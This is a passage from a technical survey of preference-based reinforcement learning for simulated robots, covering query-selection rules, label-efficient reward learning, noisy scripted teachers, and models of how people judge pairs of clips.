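In continuous control, no one can compute this. Each maximum over $\pi$ is a complete reinforcement learning problem, and the algorithm would have to solve it once for every possible answer to every candidate query. A record of 500,000 steps, in episodes of 1,000, contains more than $10^{11}$ pairs of 50-step clips. The best query might also involve a clip that the agent has never produced, and the space of possible clips is far too large to search, since a 50-step clip of HalfCheetah depends on 300 torques and a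 starting state. The average over plausible rewards is also hard to compute, because a neural network fitted to labels provides one reward function and no reliable measure of how plausible the others are.

### Rules for picking pairs

Practical algorithms replace this calculation with a rule that takes less compute. Uniform sampling picks pairs at random from the recorded behaviour. The other rules that Lee and colleagues tested start with a larger random batch of pairs and keep some of them.

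Ensemble disagreement uses several reward networks, typically three. Each network predicts the probability that the teacher will prefer the first clip, and the rule keeps the pairs for which these predictions vary most. Predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a variance of about 0.11, which makes the pair a strong candidate, while three predictions of 0.5 have zero variance.

Entropy sampling needs only one network. It keeps the pairs with the highest value of $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first clip is preferred. This value is 0.69 at $p=0.5$ and 0.33 at $p=0.9$, so the rule favours predictions close to 50%. The network may predict 50% because it was trained on no similar clips, or because it has correctly learned that the two clips are equally good. Entropy is the same in both cases, but disagreement between several networks can distinguish them,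 provided the networks differ where labels are lacking.

Coverage sampling treats the candidates as points in a space and chooses a subset such that every candidate lies close to a chosen one. This spreads the queries over different kinds of behaviour, but it does not use the reward model's predictions. A hybrid rule first keeps the most uncertain candidates and then applies coverage sampling to them.

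Lee and colleagues compared these rules by training PEBBLE on Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, ten times with each. Both uncertainty rules, disagreement and entropy, gave higher returns than the alternatives. Coverage sampling did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute. With a budget of 2,000 queries and a teacher that labels near-ties as equal, the uncertainty rules produced more ties than the others but still led to higher returns. Lee and colleagues think the uncertain pairs were informative enough to make up for the ties.

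Ties did unusually little harm in this test because the teacher recognised them and labelled them as ties. On Quadruped, agents learned better from this teacher than from one that always picked the clip with the larger sum, however small the difference. This is probably because, when a label favours one clip, the loss keeps falling as the predicted gap grows. An actual difference of 0.0001 therefore pushes the two predicted sums apart just as a large one would, whereas a tie label keeps them together. A person who has to choose between two similar clips cannot label them as a tie and may pick the wrong one. The result therefore does not show that uncertainty sampling would win with human teachers, and it comes from one task and one algorithm.

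The timing of queries mattered less. Lee and colleagues compared a constant query rate with rates that fell or rose during training, keeping the total number of labels the same. In the first session, the falling schedule made twice as many queries as the constant one, and the rising schedule made half as many. Neither brought a large gain on most tasks. This result and the 2017 finding that collecting every label at the start works badly suggest that labels need to keep arriving during training, but that their exact timing is not important.

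### Asking about what the agent does now

Rules for choosing informative pairs of clips often do little better than random choice. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the source of the clips. PEBBLE draws its queries from a buffer of everything the agent has done, including behaviour the current policy no longer produces. Like the query about policy C, a label on an old clip may improve the reward model overall without changing what the agent does next.

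To show this, they trained PEBBLE on a simple navigation task in which a point moves around a 10 × 10 square towards a goal. Uniform and disagreement sampling both usually selected clips from outside the region that the current policy visited. Sampling only from recent clips produced faster learning. The reward learned this way penalised detours more strictly than the true reward did.

Their method, query-policy alignment (QPA), therefore picks pairs at random from the most recent runs. In existing code, this only requires shrinking the buffer that queries are drawn from. QPA also trains the agent on a mixture of recent and older experience, so that it updates more often in the region the new labels describe. The two changes take about 20 lines of code. When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer on simulated walking tasks, hoping to find better behaviour elsewhere,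 performance fell.

QPA gives up accuracy in regions the agent does not visit, which is sensible as long as the agent is already moving towards good behaviour. If the agent is stuck, its recent clips all show the behaviour it is stuck in, so labels on them cannot show that a better one exists. Two clips from the same policy are also often almost equally good. Both problems arise because the available clips are too similar, so no rule for selecting among them can solve either one.

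### Exploring in order to ask better questions

RUNE, a method from 2022, changes the agent's behaviour instead of the selection rule. It adds a bonus to the learned reward wherever the reward networks disagree, so the agent seeks out states whose reward is uncertain, and clips from those states become available for comparison. The bonus is useful only if disagreement is a good measure of uncertainty, and later evidence casts doubt on that.

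In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) trained three agents at once and gave each its own reward network, all fitted to the same labels. If the networks represented the range of plausible rewards, the agents should have behaved differently. But in a navigation example, the networks became very similar and the agents' paths largely overlapped. On walking and running tasks, this population performed much like QPA, which uses one agent and doesn't estimate uncertainty.

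PB² produces the variety directly. It also trains three agents, but they share one reward model. One of them, the anchor, only maximises the learned reward. The other two receive a bonus for being recognisable. A separate network, the discriminator, looks at a state $s$ and estimates the probability $q(i \mid s)$ that agent $i$ was the one that visited it. Agent $i$ then maximises

$$\hat r(s,a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s)$$

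With three agents, the logarithm is about −1.1 if the discriminator can only guess, and rises to zero if it is certain and correct. The agent gets the bonus only while its return under the learned reward is at least 90% of the anchor's, which keeps it from becoming distinctive by behaving badly. After each round of labels, the other two agents restart from copies of the anchor's networks, and the bonus stays off for about 5,000 steps while they adapt to the new reward. The teacher compares clips across the three agents, which should make the differences easier to see.

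Driss and colleagues tested PB² on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 100 labels for Cheetah run and Walker walk, 250 for Walker run and 1,000 for Quadruped walk. Their scripted teacher answers at random when the returns of two clips differ by less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the larger one. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, clips with returns of 40 and 37 get a random label, while clips with returns of 40 and 35 get the correct one. With an error-free teacher ($\varepsilon = 0$), PB² and QPA performed about equally. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, PB² reached a return of about 750 on Walker walk, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE, and it also had a clear advantage on Quadruped walk.

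With very few labels, the results are less consistent. On the 10 × 10 navigation task, returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better. After four labels, QPA scored −406, the worst of the five methods tested, and PB² scored −211. After ten labels, QPA was the best at −112 and PB² scored −127. In a maze, PB² had the lowest score of the five after 8 labels (19, compared with 30 to 36 for the others) and the highest after 20 (146, compared with 111 for QPA). Each figure is the average of five runs, which varied widely.

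The 90% rule does not guarantee a true return at least as high as a single agent's, as the results with 8 labels in the maze and 10 on the navigation task show. Driss and colleagues state that the rule guarantees at least the performance of a single agent, but it compares returns under the learned reward, which can be wrong, especially early on. Training three agents also takes more computation than training one.

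### Planning towards uncertain outcomes

An algorithm can also find useful clips by using a learned model of the environment's dynamics to evaluate behaviour before the robot performs it. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) used such a model to generate varied queries and reported needing far fewer interactions with the environment than when learning without one.

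UBP2, which Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, introduced, learns the dynamics and the reward together from scratch. It keeps ensembles of reward, dynamics and value networks. At each step it samples many sequences of actions, uses the dynamics model to predict where each would lead, and scores the predicted paths by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\bar r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big)+\gamma^H\big(\bar q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big)$$

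Here $\bar r_t$ is the average predicted reward at step $t$, $\bar q_H$ is the estimated value of everything after the last planned step $H$, and the three $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about reward, dynamics and value. The weights $\lambda$ adapt automatically during training. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. This scoring favors actions that have high predicted reward or would provide new information. UBP2 chooses queries on the same principle, ranking pairs from the whole buffer by how high their predicted reward is and how uncertain that prediction is. When the label budget runs out, an ordinary policy network replaces the planner.

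Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks, with label budgets taken from earlier studies and 5 to 15 runs per task. They measured success averaged over a million steps of training, so both early learning and good final performance raise the score. UBP2 averaged 76.1%. The same system without the uncertainty terms and the query rule averaged 62.6%, and RUNE averaged 60.8%. UBP2's largest gain over RUNE was in opening a drawer, at 77.7% compared with 35.9%. RUNE did slightly better at pressing a coffee machine's button.

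The team also removed the components one at a time. Without the query rule the average fell to 69.3%, and without uncertainty about dynamics to 69.8%. Removing uncertainty about reward, the only kind that RUNE uses, left it almost unchanged at 75.5%. Results on individual tasks varied widely in these tests, which used only five runs each, so the components' exact order of importance is uncertain. Still, the small effect of reward uncertainty fits what Driss and colleagues found about reward ensembles.

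Nabail and colleagues also prove that UBP2's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The theorem assumes smooth dynamics and rewards, well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, a planner that always finds the best plan, and errors in the value estimates that shrink fast enough. They acknowledge that little of the theorem explicitly concerns learning from preferences, and that the neural networks they use in practice may not satisfy its assumptions.

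### Getting more from each label

Other methods train the reward model on additional data besides the labels, without changing how queries are chosen. Few-shot preference learning, for example, starts from a reward model trained on similar tasks.

SURF, from 2022, creates extra training pairs in two ways. It uses the current reward model to label pairs that no teacher has seen, and adds the confident predictions to the training data as pseudo-labels. It also cuts shorter clips out of the labelled ones and gives them the original label. Training on a confident but wrong prediction can reinforce the mistake, and cutting a clip may remove the moment that decided the teacher's answer, such as the hand reaching the drawer.

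In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran SURF alongside their own method, using a scripted teacher that made no errors. They scored each method by its normalised return, averaged over all of training. On Walker walk, SURF scored 0.47 with 50 labels, while PEBBLE scored 0.34 with 100 and 0.52 with 200, so SURF saved between half and three quarters of the labels. The saving was in the same range on Cheetah run with 50 labels and on Sweep Into, a Meta-World task, with 2,500 labels, but it was less than half on Button Press.

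Metcalf and colleagues' own method, REED, trains part of the reward model to predict what happens next. One network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and a third combines the two codes. The model then predicts the code of the next state from the combined code. This task needs no teacher, so every step the agent has taken can be used as training data. A final linear layer turns the combined code into a reward, and the labels train the model to predict preferences. The method is meant to give similar codes to actions with similar outcomes, so that a label about one carries over to the others.

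One version, distillation, trains the network to predict a code close to that of the actual next state. The other, contrastive, trains it to pick out the actual next state from a set of alternatives. Distillation usually failed on Meta-World. Successive states there are so similar that the network could satisfy the task by giving every state the same code.

Metcalf and colleagues report a tenfold saving, with 50 labels performing as well as 500 on three locomotion tasks, but their detailed results fully support this on only one. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) had already reported that the contrastive version scored 0.83 on Quadruped walk with 50 labels. PEBBLE scored 0.56 with 500. On Walker walk, the two versions scored 0.62 and 0.66 with 50 labels, and PEBBLE needed between 250 and 500 to match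 them. On Cheetah run, the contrastive version scored 0.70 with 50 labels, about the same as PEBBLE with 200, so the saving was closer to fourfold.

In a control experiment with agents that saw camera images, Metcalf and colleagues replaced the prediction task with one that only required recognising altered versions of the same image. On Walker walk with 500 labels, this raised the score from 0.11 to 0.24, while predicting the next state raised it to 0.57. Learning about the dynamics therefore contributed something beyond extra training data.

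For agents that read the joints directly, Metcalf and colleagues tested REED's separate state and action encoders without the prediction task. On Walker walk this did slightly worse than PEBBLE, so the encoders alone cannot explain REED's gain there. On Meta-World's Button Press with 2,500 labels, however, PEBBLE scored 0.37, contrastive REED 0.49 and the encoders alone 0.58. The encoders alone also did better than REED on Button Press with 5,000 labels and on Sweep Into at both label budgets. On these two tasks, the new architecture therefore accounts for the whole improvement when labels are scarce, although Metcalf and colleagues conclude that it makes no meaningful difference.

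### How the methods rank in later comparisons

The table's scores come from the 2024 experiments by Metcalf and colleagues, which again used an error-free teacher. It includes Meta-Reward-Net, a 2022 method that adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic performs. Each score averages ten runs with a typical standard deviation of about 0.2, so differences below 0.1 mean little.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net | REED (contrastive) |
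|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Walker walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
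| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

The table omits Quadruped because the published 500-label scores for SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net on that task are probably a copying error. The scores and their standard deviations match those that Metcalf and colleagues reported in 2022 for PrefPPO (an updated form of the 2017 algorithm) and its two REED variants.

RUNE extends PEBBLE but never clearly beats it in the table, and it falls well behind on Button Press and on Cheetah run with 500 labels. Driss and colleagues also found that RUNE did worse than PEBBLE at six of the eight label budgets in their two navigation tasks. SURF helps most when labels are few. On Cheetah run, it gained almost nothing from ten times as many labels, and PEBBLE overtook it.

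The ranking of query rules also changes between tasks. Entropy sampling was among the best rules on Quadruped. But when Nabail and colleagues replaced UBP2's own rule with it, the average success rate at opening a door was 0.1%, compared with about 71% for the full system. A rule that works for a walking robot can evidently fail on a task where the robot never touches the object in most recorded clips.

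Wrong labels reduce some of the gains. With 500 correct labels on Quadruped, REED raised PEBBLE's score from 0.56 to 1.1. When the teacher got one answer in ten wrong, the score rose only from 0.48 to 0.58 with distillation and 0.64 with the contrastive version. On Cheetah run, with 500 labels and the same error rate, REED did not improve the score. These figures contradict Metcalf and colleagues' claim that the benefits are especially pronounced when labels are wrong. PB²'s advantage on the locomotion tasks, by contrast, appeared only when the teacher erred on near-ties. Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 only with error-free labels, so it is unknown whether its advantage would hold with wrong labels.

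Unequal tuning may explain some of the differences. Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each task. Metcalf and colleagues chose the settings of REED's prediction task for each environment but ran the competing methods with their published settings. Nabail and colleagues tuned UBP2's planning horizon for each task, and lengthening it from 7 to 11 steps improved the results on the three tasks they show. RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net do not plan, so they have no such setting. PB² and UBP2 also have no test task in common, because Nabail and colleagues tested only on Meta-World. Driss and colleagues left it out because it often takes 2,000 to 3,000 queries, which they consider unrealistic for human teachers. In each of these three comparisons, the team that ran the tests had also designed the method that performed best.

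## How people's answers differ from the assumed teacher

Most of the experiments on saving labels used a scripted teacher that always picks the clip with the higher summed reward. A real person comparing two clips of a walking robot may mislabel them by clicking on the wrong one or misjudging which robot went further. The person may also deliberately pick the slower robot because the faster one is about to fall. That answer is correct, but an algorithm that treats it as a comparison of summed rewards may learn to favor slowness.

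Random mistakes in people's answers tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. But when the algorithm misinterprets the answers, more labels only increase its confidence in the wrong reward.

### Scripted teachers with faults

Lee and colleagues built six scripted teachers for their benchmark, B-Pref. All six start from a Bradley–Terry formula with two extra parameters:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{2}\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big)}$$

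Here $r$ is the true reward, $H$ is the length of a clip, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the clip with the larger sum. The parameter $\gamma$, which is separate from the agent's discount factor, reduces the weight of earlier steps.

- The oracle has an infinite $\beta$ and $\gamma = 1$, so it never errs. The other five each change one thing about it.
- The stochastic teacher has $\beta = 1$.
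- The mistaken teacher flips 10% of the oracle's answers.
- The skipping teacher gives no answer if both clips earn less than a threshold.
- The equal teacher declares a tie if the two sums differ by less than a threshold.
- The myopic teacher has $\gamma = 0.9$, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

Both thresholds are a tenth of the current policy's average return over the length of a clip. If the policy's return is 400 over 1,000 steps, it averages 20 per 50-step clip, so both thresholds are 2. They rise as the agent improves.

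The stochastic teacher errs mostly when the two sums are close, while the mistaken teacher is wrong 10% of the time regardless of the gap. The stochastic teacher would also make far fewer errors if a task's rewards were all multiplied by ten, so $\beta = 1$ does not mean the same reliability on every task.

Lee and colleagues reported poor results when the stochastic and mistaken teachers gave wrong labels, but PEBBLE and PrefPPO both still learned fairly efficiently from the skipping and equal teachers. The drop in performance from wrong labels varies between tasks and can be moderate. In later experiments by Metcalf and colleagues, PEBBLE lost only about a seventh of its normalised return on Quadruped when one answer in ten was wrong.

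In principle, a constant error rate should do little lasting damage. If the teacher flips 10% of otherwise perfect answers, the best prediction of the probability that the better clip is chosen falls from 100% to 90% for every pair, so the better clip still ranks higher. But if a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, the number needed to detect a given difference grows by a factor of roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 1.6 at 10%, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%. A neural network trained on a few hundred labels can also memorise the wrong ones.

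Label smoothing, a standard defence against memorising, replaces the weights (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05). Lee and colleagues found only marginal gains from it on Walker with 500 queries to the mistaken teacher. They present it as the 2017 approach of Christiano and colleagues, who actually smoothed the prediction instead of the label. Smoothing the prediction limits the effect of a single error much more. If the reward model gives the first clip a 99% chance of being preferred and the teacher picks the second, the loss is 4.6 without any correction, 4.4 with label smoothing and 2.8 with the 2017 formula, which caps it at 3.0. The test on Walker is therefore little guide to how well the 2017 correction works.

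### Filtering suspect labels

RIME, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to find and correct wrong labels. It compares each label with the reward model's prediction using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a definite choice, this divergence is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the teacher's answer. It is 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 3.0 if it was 5%. RIME keeps labels with a low divergence and flips those with a divergence high enough to suggest a mistake.

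The reward model used to filter out wrong labels is itself trained on those labels, so early in training a correct label about unfamiliar behaviour can look like a mistake. The filter works best when errors are scattered at random, because correct labels on similar pairs then outnumber them.

People probably don't make errors at random. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests RIME with scripted teachers whose chance of error depends on the clips. One errs more often when the states and actions in two clips are closer together. Another errs on the pairs for which the reward model predicts the closest total rewards. A hybrid teacher combines the two. The table lists RIME's final returns, out of a possible 1,000 and averaged over five runs.

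| Task | Wrong labels | Random errors | Similar clips | Close predictions | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 10% | 848 | 777 | 918 | 762 |
| Walker walk | 20% | 633 | 658 | 674 | 660 |
| Walker walk | 30% | 363 | 517 | 498 | 369 |
| Walker walk | 40% | 120 | 360 | 113 | 170 |
| Cheetah run | 10% | 652 | 585 | 550 | 562 |
| Cheetah run | 20% | 555 | 568 | 455 | 508 |
| Cheetah run | 30% | 473 | 381 | 182 | 295 |
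| Cheetah run | 40% | 309 | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| Quadruped walk | 10% | 575 | 443 | 460 | 326 |
| Quadruped walk | 20% | 328 | 278 | 340 | 231 |
| Quadruped walk | 30% | 313 | 214 | 195 | 156 |
| Quadruped walk | 40% | 102 | 89 | 120 | 91 |

The clearest result is on Cheetah run. With 30% of labels wrong, RIME scored 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they fell on the pairs with the closest predictions, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. With 40% wrong, the agent learned almost nothing when the errors fell on those pairs. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since the standard deviations are often above 100.

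Li and colleagues emphasise that at an error rate of 10%, their patterned errors did more harm than random ones in 20 of the 24 combinations of task and pattern they tested (83%). At an error rate of 20%, this was true of only 11 of the 24. Whether patterned errors did more harm depended more on the task than on the error rate. Over all four error rates, they were worse in 30 of 32 cases on Cheetah run, 24 on Quadruped walk and 11 on Walker walk.

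Errors on similar clips are harder to detect, but each one does less harm because the two clips are usually about equally good. This may be why RIME performed better with these errors than with random ones on Walker walk at every error rate above 10%. In a pole-balancing test, a small vision-language model mislabelled 46% of the pairs, mostly pairs of similar images, but its labels still produced a far better policy than labels with random errors at the same rate. A teacher's error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how useful its labels are.

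Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no filter. RIME came first in 6% of cases on Cheetah run, 37% on Walker walk and 44% on Quadruped walk. A method chosen at random from the four would come first 25% of the time, so RIME did better than chance on two of the three tasks. Li and colleagues nevertheless take the results as a sign that filtering often fails to help. SURF often did worst, probably because its pseudo-labels multiply the teacher's errors.

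Another method for handling wrong labels, published in 2025, trains three reward models that select clean labels for one another. Li and colleagues report that it tolerates up to 40% random errors but also needs demonstrations of the task. They could not test it because its code was not public. They also collected no human labels, so it is unknown which of their error patterns, if any, resembles people's mistakes.

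### Learning from ties

Letting the teacher rate two similar clips as equal is a simple way to avoid errors on them, and it helped on Quadruped. A teacher that could skip queries also led to better policies on that task than the oracle did.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives ties no probability, since the probabilities of the two possible choices add up to 1. Algorithms instead give a tie the weights (½, ½). If the model predicts a gap of $g$ between the two clips' reward sums, it gives the clip with the higher sum a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ of being chosen. A tie then pushes the gap towards zero with strength $p - ½$, while a label favouring that clip widens the gap with strength $1 - p$. At a gap of 2, these strengths are 0.38 and 0.12.

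If a person cannot tell two clips apart but has to choose, either answer is equally likely. Let $p$ be the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the clip with the higher predicted reward. On average, half of these answers widen the gap between the predicted rewards with strength $1-p$ and half narrow it with strength $p$, so their average effect is exactly that of a tie. Offering a tie option therefore adds no bias and removes the randomness, which matters when labels are few.

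Li and colleagues discard ties because they see no useful signal in them, which is hard to reconcile with the results on Quadruped. But the equal teacher computes the gap between two clips exactly and applies a consistent threshold, which people can't do. Li and colleagues point out that people without expertise may not notice that two clips are similar.

### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

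Even a teacher who never slips may be judging something other than summed reward. The Bradley–Terry formula, as PbRL normally uses it, is a partial-return model: only the summed rewards within the two clips affect the answer. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions in a clip are. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that any policy can achieve from state $s$. If the environment is deterministic, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$, ends in $s_H$ and earns a summed reward of $\Sigma_\sigma$ is

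$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big(\Sigma_\sigma + V^*(s_H)\big)$$

Regret measures how much return the agent lost through its actions during the clip. It is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. The regret model uses the same logistic curve, with $\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)$ in place of the difference between the sums.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In clip A, the car starts out safe but speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In clip B, the car starts out heading for the wall but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −2, a crash has a reward of −10 and all other rewards are zero.

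| | Best return from the start | Reward in the clip | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Clip B | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the partial-return model, the teacher prefers clip A 88% of the time, because the crash happens after clip A ends. Under the regret model, the teacher almost always prefers clip B. The two models agree in a deterministic environment if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The short clips in PbRL rarely do both.

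When outcomes are partly random, Knox and colleagues measure regret by the expected result of each action, so a driver gets no credit for good luck. If the teacher instead judges by partial return and never errs, the agent cannot always learn from the labels whether to gamble. Suppose the agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chance. The gamble is better, because it is worth 0.5 on average. The teacher ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. The ranking would be the same if a win were worth only 9, but the gamble would then average −0.5 and the safe action would be better. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels from a regret teacher always determine the optimal policies.

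To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants learned and played several rounds of a game in which they drove a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid with a destination worth \$50, sheep that cost \$50 to hit, and small costs for each step. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who scored badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

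Random guessing gives an average loss of 0.69 on these answers. The partial-return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they typically assigned the person's actual answer a probability of about 54% and 57% respectively. The regret model was better, but neither predicted people well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, which partial return cannot explain.

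The choice of model also affected what the agent learned. When Knox and colleagues split the data into sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. However, part of the data came from a second round of queries designed only to improve the partial-return model's results, and without that round its policies were worse than random driving.

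### Do people know the best policy?

The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less likely when people have little expertise. They designed the delivery task so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to find, and the regret model still performed better. However, the participants had learned the reward in dollars and had practised driving the van. Few people have comparable experience of choosing torques for a four-legged robot, and it is hard to say how much a stumble reduces the return without knowing how well the robot could recover.

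People may also overlook what the agent can currently do. In *MENTOR*, where people compare intermediate goals instead of clips, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) expect them to favour goals close to the final one, even if the agent cannot reach them yet. Their system therefore penalises goals that are too far away according to a learned distance measure. The regret model has a similar problem, because it measures each action against an optimal policy that may be far from the agent's current one.

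The regret model also takes a lot of computation to use, because $V^*$ depends on the reward, so the algorithm would have to solve a new reinforcement learning problem each time its reward estimate changed. Knox and colleagues avoided this on the grid by assuming a linear reward and combining the precomputed results of a fixed set of policies. The later method, contrastive preference learning, avoids it by learning a policy directly from the regret model.

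If people do judge by regret, algorithms that assume partial return fit the wrong quantity. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. The fitted "reward" is then an estimate of the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. If the estimate were exact, the mistake would be harmless, because only optimal behaviour keeps the total at zero. But the labels do not determine the zero point, and adding a constant can change the best policy when episodes vary in length. The advantage can also be a much more complicated function than the reward, so learning it may take more labels. For example, a running robot's reward may be little more than its speed, while the advantage of a torque depends on what could happen afterwards.

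### Moments that count more than others

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, drop two other assumptions: that the reward depends only on the current state and action, and that every step in a clip counts equally. Their model replaces the sum of rewards with a weighted sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the entire clip. Both come from a transformer, a network that learns which parts of a sequence are relevant to one another. The weight of a step is the average attention it receives from the steps of the clip, so the weights add up to 1.

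Suppose one clip shows an ant robot walking well for nine steps, earning 1 each time, then flipping over on the tenth for a reward of −2. A second clip shows an ant shuffling along at 0.3 per step. With equal weights, the first clip scores 0.7 and the second 0.3, so the teacher should prefer the first. If half the weight falls on the flip, the first clip scores −0.5 and the teacher should prefer the second. In a maze task, Kim and colleagues found that the weights rose sharply when the ant turned towards the goal or flipped over.

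The policy maximises the unweighted sum of $\hat r_t$, although the weighted sum was fitted to the labels. Kim and colleagues leave the use of weights in policy training to later work.

The researchers tested the model on recorded behaviour, so the agents gathered no new experience. The comparison included a standard reward model and one that remembers earlier steps but gives them equal weight. The researchers labelled the clips themselves, with 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset, and repeated the tests with an error-free scripted teacher. The table gives averages over four datasets in each group, using D4RL scores for the maze and walking tasks and success rates for the robot arm.

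| Tasks | Teacher | Standard model | Memory, equal weights | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Ant in a maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |
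| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

With human labels, the Preference Transformer did far better than the other models in the mazes. This is not good evidence that people weight some moments more, because it also did better there with labels from a scripted teacher that weights every step equally and judges each one without regard to history. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer learns a better-shaped reward. Comparing it with the equal-weight model also does not isolate the effect of the weights, because the two networks have different architectures.

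There is stronger evidence that people's judgments depend on what happened earlier. With 300 human comparisons, an agent trained with the Preference Transformer learned to make a hopper do a double backflip, while an agent with a standard reward model did not. The right reward for a rotation depends on whether the hopper has already completed one, which its current joint angles do not show.

### Human and scripted labels on the same tasks

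Kim and colleagues found that their own answers often disagreed with the scripted teacher's. In one pair of maze clips, the scripted teacher chose the ant closer to the goal, although it was lying on its back, while the human labeller chose the other ant. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading.

Part of this disagreement came from the labellers' instructions, which were to mark down an ant that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was nearer to the goal than the other ant. A scripted teacher with a penalty for falling might have agreed with them more often. The example shows that the benchmark's reward leaves out something people care about, but it is weaker evidence of how people judge clips in general.

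*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent comparison. Its method, VOTP, starts from ten labelled pairs and uses video similarity to label thousands more. The human labels for the walking tasks came from the Preference Transformer study, and those for the four Meta-World tasks came from four people outside robotics.

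| Task | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert data | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay data | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert data | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Door open | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Drawer open | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Plate slide | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep into | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The two Walker2d datasets account for the entire gap. On the other five tasks, human labels did slightly better on average. The fall from 108.1 to 90.8 is large compared with the variation between runs, but it may not mean that human labels are generally worse. Kim and colleagues used 100 human comparisons on the same data, and all three of their reward models scored between 108 and 111. With only ten labels, a few unusual answers could do a lot of harm, especially when the algorithm copies them to thousands of other pairs.

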